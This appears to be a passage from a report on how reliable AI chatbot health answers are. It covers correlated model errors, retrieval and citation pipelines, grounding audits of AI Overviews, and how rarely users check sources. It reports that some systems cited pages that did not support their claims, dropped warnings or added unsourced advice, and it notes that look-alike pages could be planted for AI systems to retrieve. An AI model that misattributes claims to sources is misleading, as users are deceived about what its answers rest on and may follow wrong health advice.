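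In *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering* (2026), Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues put 169 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 AI models, once without help and once with a report compiled from a radiology reference, the same for every model. With the report, the median share of models giving the most common answer rose from 85% to 97%. Individual models also improved, especially the smaller ones, and the average share choosing the right answer rose from 74% to 81%. But the most common answer was right on 149 questions with the report and 153 without it, so greater agreement did not make the group's answer more accurate.

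On 11 of the questions, the report made the models agree more while their most common answer was wrong. The researchers also tested 15 of the models with ordinary retrieval instead of the compiled report, which made their answers more alike but did not significantly increase the share that were right. Consumer chatbots that search the web are probably closer to this setup than to the one with the carefully compiled report.

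The pages that a chatbot cites may also be written by AI. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They ran an AI-text detector on 19,154 of the pages cited in the answers, and it classed about 16% as AI-generated. The share ranged from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. The true overall share is probably higher, since the detector missed nearly a third of a sample of articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written text. An AI-written page can be accurate, but a user who finds that it supports the chatbot's answer may only be comparing one model's output with another's.

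Several sources can agree because they all repeat the same false claim. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) about "bixonimania", an eye condition they had made up. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by that April Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were all describing it as real, and that some scientists later cited the preprints. Someone who asked all three chatbots and then found a scientific paper that mentioned bixonimania might have counted four sources, but all four went back to one team. At least one of the preprints included a statement that the whole paper was made up, so opening it would have been a better check than asking another chatbot.

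### A forum post that began with a chatbot

Copying is harder to spot on a patient forum, where a member may retell a chatbot's answer in her own words. *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (He, 2026) examines 337 discussions that involved AI on House086, China's largest online community for lymphoma patients and their carers. In one, a frightened patient asked for help after a chatbot gave an alarming reading of some medical reports. Other members looked at screenshots of the same reports, reassured the patient and offered practical suggestions. Only one briefly mentioned that the AI might have misread the reports.

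He found this was typical. Members often responded to the poster's medical or emotional concern and ignored the AI's role, even when the poster had asked for help comparing its answer with other information. When they discussed the AI, they were more often cautious than approving. He used a language model to code the discussions and checked the results by himself, so the exact proportions are less certain than the general pattern.

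The opening post in that discussion repeats a chatbot's claim, so a reader who has already asked a chatbot should not count it as another opinion. The members who replied had an independent basis for their views, as Goldman's test requires, because they read the reports themselves. But hardly anyone contradicted the AI, so a later visitor could easily conclude that the forum had accepted its claim.

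People on Reddit do not seem to be handing over much of their advice-giving to chatbots. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, ran AI-text detectors on 274,411 posts and 223,775 comments. The share of AI-written posts rose only two to three percentage points more in communities where people ask for information than in hobby communities, and comments showed no such difference. The comparison would miss an increase common to both kinds of community, and detectors cannot catch someone who restates a chatbot's answer in their own words.

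### Asking a second chatbot

Asking the same chatbot again is the weakest check. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had a small open model answer medical exam questions eight times each. All eight answers were identical on 746 questions, and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). Eight identical answers show that the model isn't guessing, but it can still have learned something false.

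A second chatbot is more likely to make different mistakes if it comes from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. This overlap was greater between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

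In February 2026, Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik put 100 medical genetics questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, in English and in Turkish (*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, 2026). Of the 1,000 answers, 23 were wrong. Sixteen of these were answers to the same five questions, and the wrong answers to each of those questions were identical. The errors clustered in multistep probability calculations and in facts that had changed over time. A second chatbot may therefore be a poor way to check whether the first is relying on an outdated guideline, since both may have learned the old one.

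Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel of AI models contains. Nine models from seven model families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their answers were checked against the majority view of 100 people. The effective number of independent votes is k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ), where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli measured φ at 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, two models are worth about 1.4, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

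The sentence test is harsh because the people who supplied its answer key often disagreed with each other. Models do much better on questions with clear answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 difficult science questions and on none of 530 maths problems. Two of those six answers were actually correct but in an unexpected format. Models don't always fail together on medical tests either. In *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions*, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each missed fewer than 10 of 233 questions and tended to miss different types.

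People share errors too, since doctors learn from the same textbooks, but they appear to share fewer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, three models with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

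When two current chatbots agree on a well-covered question, such as whether to combine St John's wort with sertraline, they are very probably right, mainly because either would be right alone. The second chatbot adds least on questions the first is likely to get wrong, which are the ones where the user most needs a check.

### What comparing is still good for

Disagreement can still be a useful warning when sources are not independent. Suppose the blogger who copies half the time had called the cough medicine unsafe. He can't have been copying the website, so his disagreement lowers her confidence from 80% back to 50%, just as an independent blogger's would. But a blogger who copies will disagree less often. Out of 100 such questions, the website will be wrong on 20. An independent blogger would contradict it on 16 of those, one who copies half the time on 8, and one who always copies on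 none.

Tests of AI models also suggest that disagreement is a useful warning sign. In *Performance of Large Language Models in the Non-English Context*, six models all missed the same 16 questions from Chinese medical exams, but on 13 of those questions their wrong answers differed, so anyone comparing all six would have known that at least one was wrong. In the radiology study, typically 97% of the models with the shared report chose the most common answer when it was right, compared with 59% when it was wrong.

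She can also ask the chatbot for the best case against its answer. Wang and colleagues searched for evidence against each unanimous answer, showed it to the model and had it answer again. The model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers but only 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. So if the chatbot changes its answer, that is a reason to doubt the first one. If it keeps its answer, she learns little, because the model in the study also kept most of its wrong answers.

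Disagreement does not tell her which source is right, and counting votes is a poor way to find out. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The right answer may also appear among the replies less often for health questions, because people type them without the options a multiple-choice test provides. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that at least one model almost always picked the right answer to difficult science questions when given options. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, some of them got no correct answer from any model. A later section covers what an assistant should do when its sources conflict.

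Some of what she learns by comparing sources doesn't depend on whether they are independent, because she can judge it herself. Suppose only the chatbot warns against adding certain migraine drugs, and she remembers that she has just started one. She can ask the pharmacist about the warning, wherever it came from. Goldman similarly distinguishes believing an expert because one can follow the argument from believing an expert who merely seems the better of two.

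The same applies to an option she had not thought of. If a forum member writes that their sertraline did nothing until the doctor raised the dose, she can ask her own doctor about that without deciding how reliable the member is. But two sources that draw on the same pages will tend to leave out the same things, so she is more likely to find a missing caveat or option by reading a different kind of source than by asking a second chatbot.

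## How a chat answer selects, merges and cites its sources

An AI system that looks things up before answering usually turns the question into one or more searches, retrieves pages, picks out passages, writes a single text and attaches citations. Companies publish little about how their own products do this, and the details change often, so outsiders know the general design better than how any particular product works. A chatbot that answers from its training alone writes without searching and has no retrieved pages to cite.

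### From the question to a set of pages

The woman on sertraline might type, "I've been on sertraline for two months and a friend swears by St John's wort, would it hurt to try it?" Many systems first rewrite a question like this into shorter searches, such as "sertraline St John's wort interaction" and "serotonin syndrome symptoms". Google calls running several searches for one question "query fan-out". These searches may well be better than the ones she would write, because she might not know that pharmacists use the word "interaction". But wording affects which pages come back, and "St John's wort for low mood" would probably bring up more shops and fewer warnings. Someone who types her own searches knows what she asked for and can try other words. Some chatbots list the searches they ran, but the user has to look for the list.

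The system then retrieves pages. On a results page she would see all the candidates, including those she didn't open, with any paid ones labelled "Sponsored". In a chat answer she sees at most the pages the system cited, which are often different from those on the results page. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. Of the websites these overviews cited, 29.8% appeared nowhere on the first page of ordinary results for the same search, although Google describes AI Overviews as backed up by "top web results". Those websites scored slightly higher on credibility ratings than the others, and few of them were social media.

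Retrieval can also make mistakes that a person would spot at a glance. *Sources of Truth* (Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) audited the citations in AI answers about mental health and found a few wrong pages with names similar to the right ones. A question about anxiety medicines produced a link to Wikipedia's article on mayonnaise, alongside a dozen links to the Mayo Clinic. Another, about how doctors diagnose depression, produced a link to the perfume company DSM-Firmenich, presumably because the standard diagnostic manual is called the DSM. These mistakes did no harm, but the researchers point out that somebody could publish misleading health advice on pages with names similar to trusted ones for AI systems to pick up.

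### From the pages to one text

Systems commonly split long web pages into passages and give the model those that best match the search. The foot of the HSE page, which lists its review dates and credits the NHS, doesn't address whether St John's wort is safe, so a system that selects by relevance is unlikely to include it. On other pages, the system may also leave out the author's name, or the shopping basket that would have shown her the page belonged to a seller.

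An AI answer can also leave out a source's warnings. That may be why an AI summary recommended a diet to the man with gallstones while citing a Mayo Clinic article that had debunked it. A description of a diet reads like advice once it is separated from the paragraph rejecting it. Nobody outside Google can tell whether this happened.

The model then writes one text from the passages it has, and disagreement between sources is easily lost at this point. Someone who read the NHS, Mayo Clinic and Beyond Blue pages would notice that Mayo Clinic is less strict about the herb than the NHS, and might wonder why. A chat answer could report all three in the same tone, or keep only the NHS's advice. BMJ's *Invisible prescribers* (2025) makes this complaint about Google's summaries. A model can name its sources and describe their differences, but the reader depends on it to do so.

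Communication researchers had terms for a milder version of this problem before chatbots were common. Context collapse, in the sense used here, happens when different kinds of material appear in one uniform format, so readers lose the cues to how seriously they should take each piece. Source blindness is the failure to notice or weigh where information came from. In *Scrolling Past Public Health Campaigns*, Pearson and Cappella use the narrower phrase "information context collapse" for social media feeds that change topic with each post.

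George Pearson's doctoral research treats information context collapse and the amount of content as predictors of source blindness, according to Ohio State's *Pearson's Dissertation Published* (2020). Grabmeier's *How social media makes it difficult to identify real news* describes the experiment. Pearson showed 370 people an invented social media site on which every post carried the name and a short description of its source. Some sources were credible, such as a professional news organisation called "Washington Daily News", while others were not, such as "Hot Moon", a group of amateur writers. People reported paying less attention to the sources when news and entertainment were mixed than when posts were grouped by topic.

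A chat answer merges its sources more than Pearson's site did, where each post kept its source beside it. If his finding extends to chatbots, readers should find it even harder to keep track of who claimed what. But his participants rated their own attention, and a chat answer about a herb does not mix medicine with jokes, as his site did. Labels may not help much. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts* reports an online experiment in which most readers "practically ignored" the information about where a text came from. Of those who noticed that an AI had written it, only 3% mentioned this when they wrote messages of their own.

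### Attaching the citations

A system can attach citations in at least two ways. It can number the passages before the model reads them and have the model put the right number after each sentence, or it can let the model write first and then look for pages that match the finished sentences. Both methods produce the same kind of link, so the reader can't tell which one the system used.

*Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* reports a test of Microsoft's Copilot on dietary supplements. In 52 of 540 responses (9.6%), Copilot cited a page that did not contain the claim. Usually the claim was about a supplement's health effect, and the linked page gave no evidence for that effect or did not mention it. The researchers think that Copilot made up the claim and then attached an existing but irrelevant page. When it did follow its sources, it mostly repeated them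 without evaluating them, including misleading claims from unreliable websites.

A chat answer may cite a real page that doesn't support its claim, and a reader who checks only that the link works won't notice. According to the review *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, earlier chatbots often gave no references unless the user asked, and sometimes cited books and articles that did not exist. Those made-up references are easier to detect because their links don't work.

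The links in a chat answer carry little information about their sources. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) examined how nine AI systems displayed references in July 2025. All nine put them within the text, seven used icons and five used numbers. Seven let the reader preview a source by hovering over its marker. A number shows only that a source exists, while an icon may also show whose website it is. Readers usually have to click to find the author, the date and the publisher's stake in the topic. The next section covers how often they do.

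Asking a chatbot to list its sources has little effect on its citations. Nguyen and colleagues added "List your Sources." to the question in half of their English tests. The average number of citations rose from 16.6 to 19.9, almost entirely because ChatGPT cited more, and the share of each type of source changed by no more than about two percentage points.

A chat answer can be hard to trace later. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride from his diet and replaced table salt with sodium bromide. He was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors could not retrieve the conversation, so they never learned exactly what advice he got. If he had been following a web page, they could probably have found it.

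### Which pages AI answers cite

Most health pages that AI systems cite come from organisations a careful reader would probably choose too. Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, put 100 common health questions to ChatGPT on 11 January 2026, asked for links each time, and classified the 615 pages it cited. Three-quarters came from established sources such as hospitals, government bodies, journals and Wikipedia. Wikipedia and two American hospital groups, Mayo Clinic and Cleveland Clinic, each supplied about 10%.

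Someone who opened those pages often still couldn't tell who wrote them or when. No author was named on 64.7% of them, 70.4% had no statement that a medical professional had reviewed the text, and 40.7% were undated or dated from before 2020. So some of the source information missing from a chat answer was also missing from the page. These details are also a poor guide to quality. Only 13.4% of the government pages had a medical review statement, compared with 71.1% of those from commercial health sites, so a reader who insisted on one would favor the commercial sites.

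Which sources a person sees depends on the product and the question. Nguyen and colleagues tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service, along with Google's AI Overviews, in June and July 2026. They collected 1,140 responses, 600 of them to 20 English questions asked repeatedly. Government and commercial health sites each supplied 22.6% of the English citations, and academic sources 21.6%. ChatGPT cited government sites most, Perplexity academic ones and Google commercial ones. Ten websites accounted for 43.6% of the English citations, so two products that agree may well be drawing on the same page. For questions about medicines, the share from commercial sites rose to 33.7%, mainly from sites such as Drugs.com and GoodRx.

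About 7% of the responses had no citations, including 14.5% of ChatGPT's but only one of Perplexity's 380. People who asked in languages other than English often fared worse, although the researchers tested only three questions in each. ChatGPT gave no sources for a third of its responses in Twi, a Ghanaian language, and Google gave none for 30% of its responses in Hindi. Questions in Spanish mostly led to Spanish-language pages on US government websites, which may be of limited use to someone in Peru.

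The most dangerous detail for a chat answer to lose about a source is its commercial interest. The press release *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes how researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada asked six chatbots whether stem cells help with autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy. Their 540 queries covered five cities and produced 5,025 links. Of these links, 23.4% led to businesses that sell treatments, and 3.7% led to government and other public institutions. Many of the businesses made unsupported claims about what stem cells can do.

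The share of links that went to sellers was 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok. Differences this large suggest that the companies can reduce such links. A link puts a clinic in the same list as a university, though it does not prove that the chatbot recommended the clinic's treatment. About 17% of the links to sellers went to clinics offering a behavioural therapy for autism that nobody had asked about. The researchers believe these clinics had published pages on stem cells only to appear in related searches.

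### What happened to 3,611 health questions

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) examines which pages Google's AI Overviews cite, whether those pages support the text, and whether the text is right. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with a marking scheme written by doctors. The researchers selected the 3,611 that were in English and about a health problem, and entered them into Google word for word on 16–18 September 2026. An overview appeared for 96.4% of them. Overviews that cited any pages cited 8.5 on average.

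Of the top five ordinary search results, 44.4% were also among the overview's citations. Cleveland Clinic made up 8.0% of the top-five results but 4.7% of the cited pages, and the NHS made up 3.1% of the results but 1.5% of the cited pages. The commercial sites WebMD and Healthline made up slightly more of the citations than of the results. Some of these differences are probably due to the comparison itself, since an overview cites more than five pages and well-known hospitals appear less often further down any list. The cited pages also scored lower on four of six standard criteria for health websites, such as disclosing conflicts of interest, but the differences were small, at most a fifth of a standard deviation.

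Other researchers disagree about whether AI search cites worse sources. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), based on 24,000 queries in 243 countries, reports that AI search shows significantly more low-credibility sources than traditional search. Xu and colleagues found the opposite for AI Overviews. They compared the overviews' citations with the whole first page of results. For health searches, 21.5% of the links on that page went to social media and similar sites, twice the share in the overviews. Agnoli and colleagues compared the citations with only the top five results after removing videos, and Google tends to fill those places with hospitals and government bodies. The findings of Xu and Agnoli can both be true if AI Overviews choose better sources than the first page as a whole and slightly worse ones than its top results.

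Agnoli and colleagues measured grounding, or how well a cited page supports the statement it is attached to. They divided the overviews into 24,060 statements, each a paragraph or a bullet point. Of these, 17.8% were headings or conversational remarks, and 20.8% were factual claims with no citation, about a quarter of all the factual statements. Another 10.9% were impossible to judge because at least one cited page was unreadable. HallOumi, an AI model built to compare statements with source documents, checked the remaining 12,175 and judged 47.1% of them supported.

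HallOumi turned out to be stricter than people. Two researchers judged 100 of the statements themselves. HallOumi agreed on 51 of the 67 that they considered supported (76.1%, its sensitivity) and on 30 of the 33 that they considered unsupported (90.9%, its specificity). A standard formula corrects for such errors:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

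These figures give a corrected share of (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1), or about 56.7%. The correction depends on only 100 statements, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 45.3% to 68.6%. Only one of the two researchers judged each statement, so there is no way to know how often they would have disagreed.

In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included instructions to keep the child awake, advice that appeared in none of the cited pages.

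The share of overviews that cited no sources rose with the risk of the question, from 6.4% for low-risk questions to 8.1% for medium-risk and 17.6% for high-risk ones, which included possible emergencies. Much of this gap seems to come from the way the researchers asked. HealthBench contains many conversations with several messages, and they joined these into a single long search that few people would type. Among single questions of 44 words or fewer, the share still rose with risk, but only from 4.3% to 6.5% and 7.5%.

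### Why estimates of grounding differ

Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims in AI Overviews, and about 95% of those on health. These figures are higher than 56.7% because the teams counted different things.

| Audit | Answers checked | Compared with | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, all topics | 7,491 AI Overviews | Every page the overview cited | Grok 4.1 Fast, an AI model | 89.0% of claims supported |
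| Xu and colleagues, health only | At most 74 AI Overviews | Every page the overview cited | Grok 4.1 Fast | 94.8% of claims supported |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,474 AI Overviews on health | Only the pages attached to that statement | HallOumi, corrected | 56.7% of checkable cited statements supported |
| *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* | 540 Copilot responses on supplements | The linked pages | The researchers | 9.6% of responses credited a claim to a page without it |

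The difference in the third column is probably the most important. When an overview puts the wrong link beside a fact that another of its links contains, Xu and colleagues count the claim as supported and Agnoli and colleagues do not. Agnoli and colleagues' method is closer to what happens when a reader clicks on the link next to a sentence. The questions also differed. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, of which only 278 were about health, while the HealthBench questions were long and often complicated. The share of supported statements fell from 52.2% for the simplest questions to 46.3% for the most complex, before correction.

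Both teams used AI models as judges, though Xu and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts. Xu and colleagues found that no cited page mentioned the fact in 7.0% of claims, a cited page contradicted it in 2.7%, and the cited pages contradicted each other in 1.4%. Readers cannot detect any of these problems from the overview alone.

### A supported answer can be wrong

Agnoli and colleagues then had GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, mark each overview against the doctors' criteria. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Omissions accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, so the accuracy score does not mean that nearly half of the content was false. By a general criterion, 93.4% of the overviews contained no factual errors. But where the doctors had named a specific wrong or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the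 overviews made it. One such claim was that blood levels should be checked every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

How well an overview's citations supported it (its grounding) was almost uncorrelated with its combined score for accuracy and completeness, at 0.01. Overviews with no citations scored 40.4%, and those with citations scored 39.2%.

An answer can match its cited source and still be bad advice. If a shop claims on its website that St John's wort is safe with other medicines, and a chatbot repeats this with a link, the answer matches its source but is dangerous. An answer can also match a good page but leave out a warning the reader needed. A model may also give correct advice it learned in training, that St John's wort and sertraline don't mix, but link to a page about sertraline and alcohol, which doesn't support it.

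The researchers offer three explanations: the pages may be out of date or lack a medical consensus, Gemini may rely mostly on what it learned in training, or it may write the answer first and look for citations afterwards. They could not distinguish between these without comparing Gemini's answers with and without search.

The result is also weaker than it looks, because measurement errors push a correlation towards zero. HallOumi had only about four statements to judge per overview and disagreed with people on 19 of 100. GPT-4.1 did not agree very closely with doctors (0.71, where 1 is perfect), though doctors agreed with each other about as well (0.68). The marking scheme was written for longer answers than Google gives and mostly penalised omissions, whereas grounding concerns only what an overview included. Among the short single questions, the correlation was slightly positive (0.06).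 Agnoli and colleagues advise against treating their figures as absolute measures of quality.

Sources may still improve accuracy, since the system that answered from Memorial Sloan Kettering's own articles on herbs beat general-purpose models that had no access to them. But the study suggests that readers should not take a row of links, or even one link that checks out, as a sign that the rest of the answer is right. Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that overviews citing more credible websites were hardly more faithful to those sites.

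### How often health answers draw on forums

AI answers to health questions rarely cite patient forums. Social media, forums and video together made up 3.0% of the English citations that Nguyen and colleagues analyzed. Google's share was higher, at 8.2%, but 7.7 percentage points of that came from YouTube, where both hospitals and patients post videos. Reddit, Facebook and similar sites made up the remaining 0.5% or so. Xu and colleagues put the share for health overviews at 10.7%, using a list that also includes YouTube and Instagram. Reddit alone supplied 0.87% of citations across all topics.

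These questions may understate the role of forums, because most had a textbook answer. Someone who asks what it feels like to come off sertraline wants to hear about people's experiences, and forums have more of those than hospital websites do. The audits also provide the least evidence about the forum posts that AI systems do cite. Agnoli and colleagues left Reddit and Quora out of their comparisons because their software could not reliably read them, Xu and colleagues did not check claims against social media pages, and Jacques and colleagues had no category for forums.

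When an answer does cite a thread, the link normally shows which website it came from. None of these audits recorded whether the text also made clear that the claim was one patient's experience. Forum posts used in training leave no link, and there are probably a great many of them, since Reddit has licensed its content to both Google and OpenAI. If a model learned from such posts that St John's wort makes people drowsy, it could list drowsiness among the side effects found in clinical trials, and the reader could not tell that the claim came from a forum post.

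## Whether people check the sources behind an AI answer

Adding links is the usual response to the objection that chat answers hide their sources. Suppose a chatbot tells the woman on sertraline not to take St John's wort, and links to the NHS, Memorial Sloan Kettering and a shop that sells herbs. The links give her much of what a page of search results would have. She can discount the shop and open the NHS page to check whether it gives the warning.

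Links protect a reader from a wrong answer only if she notices them, opens at least one, reads enough to judge whether the page supports the answer, and changes her mind if it doesn't. Cited pages often fail to support the statements beside them, so a careful reader would often find problems. It matters which answers people check as well as how many, because links would work well even if people checked only one answer in twenty, provided the answers they checked were usually wrong.

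### How often people open the links

The best evidence on everyday behaviour comes from Google's AI Overviews. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, 2026) recorded the web browsing of 900 consenting US adults in March 2025, including 68,879 different Google searches. About 18% of the searches produced an overview. People clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of their visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one.

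The 1% figure is probably too low. The researchers counted only the first three links in each overview, and they collected the overviews in April, when some may have changed. Most searches also have nothing to do with health, and few people would check the source for a film's running time. Still, the true figure would have to be many times higher for checking to be common. The drop in ordinary clicks is harder to interpret. It persisted after the researchers allowed for each person's habits and for the length and wording of the search, but overviews may appear mainly for searches that a short answer can settle.

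People check more when an experiment makes them think about the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers. Some saw no citations, while others saw one or five, shown as small numbers that revealed a web address under the mouse. Participants used the mouse to check a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%). Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 (42%) checked at least once. A check could mean only looking at the address, so fewer people will have read a page.

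Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from the nine AI systems they examined. They did not mention the references, to see whether the students would use them unprompted. The rates of hovering over references and clicking on them were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with systems whose references were poor.

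We can't learn much about patients from twelve students answering general-knowledge questions, such as why leaves change colour. Low rates can also mislead when an answer has many references. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 per answer, so if the rate counts individual references, someone who opened exactly one page for each answer would score only about 11%, despite checking a source every time. The students may also have read the names of sources without moving the mouse.

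### What people say about checking

Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people on Prolific in May 2024 about the health information they had found online in the past year. Of the 63 who had used chatbots, 12 (19.4%) said they had cross-checked the information and 30 (48.4%) said they had followed it. (The percentages fit 62 answers, so one person apparently skipped the questions.) Both percentages were lower than those for search engines, health websites, forums and social media.

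The fact that four-fifths of chatbot users did not check the sources does not show that they all believed what they read. Over-reliance means accepting an answer that the person would have rejected had they checked it. About half of these people did not follow the chatbot's information at all, so they had no reason to check it.

The concern is people who followed the information without checking it. Yun and Bickmore do not report how many did so, but the totals give a range. Since 12 people checked, between 18 and all 30 of the followers did not, which is 29% to 48% of chatbot users. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for the other sources.

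| Where the information came from | Users | Cross-checked it | Followed it | Followed it without cross-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 291 | 49.5% | 63.2% | 14–51% |
| Health websites | 203 | 31.0% | 65.0% | 34–65% |
| Social media | 119 | 36.4% | 50.0% | 14–50% |
| Patient forums | 84 | 22.6% | 58.3% | 36–58% |
| Chatbots | 63 | 19.4% | 48.4% | 29–48% |

Based on these figures, chatbot users may have been no more careless than people who read forums or health websites. Those who followed a chatbot without checking relied on it too much only if it was wrong, and the survey did not cover whether it was.

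The chatbot group is also very small, at 63 people. If they were a random sample, the true share who cross-check could be anywhere from about 11% to 30%, which includes the rate for forums. The gap between chatbots and social media in following advice amounts to about one person. Only the difference in checking between chatbots and search engines is clearly too large to be chance, and differences in how people used the two could explain it. People probably searched the web far more often than they asked a chatbot during the year, so they had more chances to check something. More search engine users also asked about medicines (51%, compared with 27% of chatbot users), and a question about a drug deserves more checking than one about exercise.

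When people did check a chatbot's answer, they mostly searched Google or went to established health websites. None of the 16 methods they described involved asking a health professional, compared with 40 of the 132 methods described for checking search results. Using AI came up in only 5 of 214 descriptions (2.3%) of how people checked search engines and health websites.

That may have changed, at least for some patients. In *Trust and verification in AI-enabled physician chatbots for chronic disease management*, Alzghaibi (2026) surveyed 475 people in Saudi Arabia with diabetes or high blood pressure, and 55% agreed that they used a chatbot to verify health information they had seen online. The respondents came from WhatsApp and Facebook support groups, where people see a lot of unverified advice, and agreeing with a statement is easier than volunteering a method. The two surveys therefore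 don't measure a rise from 2.3% to 55%. But they do suggest that some people now use chatbots to check other sources. The chatbot's links matter more for these people, because they show whether its answer relied on the page being checked.

Surveys about checking in general get much higher figures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly, and 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, 3.9% never and 1.4% always. This is compatible with a 1% click rate on cited links, since "some of the time" could mean once a month. The most common method was to look for more information online, which a count of those clicks would miss.

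A diary can record what people do more accurately than a survey about the past year. In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) had people learn about nutrition and meal planning for eight days and keep a diary of how they did it. One group used ChatGPT and the other used Google with AI Overviews switched off. People described checking something against another source in 27 of the 140 Google entries but in only 3 of the 98 ChatGPT entries, two of them by the same person. In three more ChatGPT entries, people said they intended to verify the information but did not describe doing so.

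Three entries are too few to establish that people intend to check and then don't. The comparison with Google is also somewhat unfair, because Google users could check one page against another within the assigned tool, while ChatGPT users had to go elsewhere. Only 14 of the 40 people assigned to ChatGPT and 21 of the 40 assigned to Google finished the study, and Mittal and colleagues warn against treating the counts as measurements.

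### Who checks, and which answers

People who rarely check sources might still check the answers that are wrong. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested this with 199 people and six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot answered each question and gave links, and the researchers made half of the answers wrong. Participants could also use any other source. A button beside the chatbot opened a Google search for the question, and a browser extension recorded the pages participants visited.

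Most people opened pages other than AI tools on either all six questions (82 people) or none (63 people). Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether they looked elsewhere. People were less likely to look elsewhere if they generally trusted chatbots more, and more likely to if they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. That judgment was unreliable, since it also led them to reject correct answers.

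When people check out of habit, they can catch wrong answers only as often as they check, so the people who never checked had no chance of catching an error. This may differ for health questions, because people usually know something about their own bodies and would notice advice that didn't fit. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 39% gave the importance of the subject as a reason for double-checking. But a question's importance doesn't show that the answer is wrong, and a wrong answer about a familiar drug can look ordinary.

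The chatbot's own links made up only 1% of the non-AI pages that Yazan and colleagues' participants opened. Those who wanted to check an answer found their own pages, which the button made easy. Searching independently may be the better method, because a chatbot's citations come from the same process as its answer. But in this experiment, people who opened more non-AI pages were no more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions for which ordinary search results contain tempting wrong answers, so the web was an unusually poor check.

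In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents*, Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people to think aloud while using a chatbot to look into imagined health problems, such as migraines or high blood pressure. Five compared its answers with familiar sites such as Mayo Clinic. Some tested the chatbot by starting with questions whose answers they already knew, such as what a migraine is. Nearly all chatbots can answer such easy questions, so passing this test is weak evidence that a chatbot will answer harder ones correctly.

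Three of the 15 people asked for references so they could verify the answer. Some of the references were research papers they couldn't follow or sources they had never heard of, and their confidence fell, though the answers may have been good. A link to NHS advice would have served them better than a link to the trial behind that advice, even though the trial is more direct evidence.

### What citations, warnings and tone do to trust

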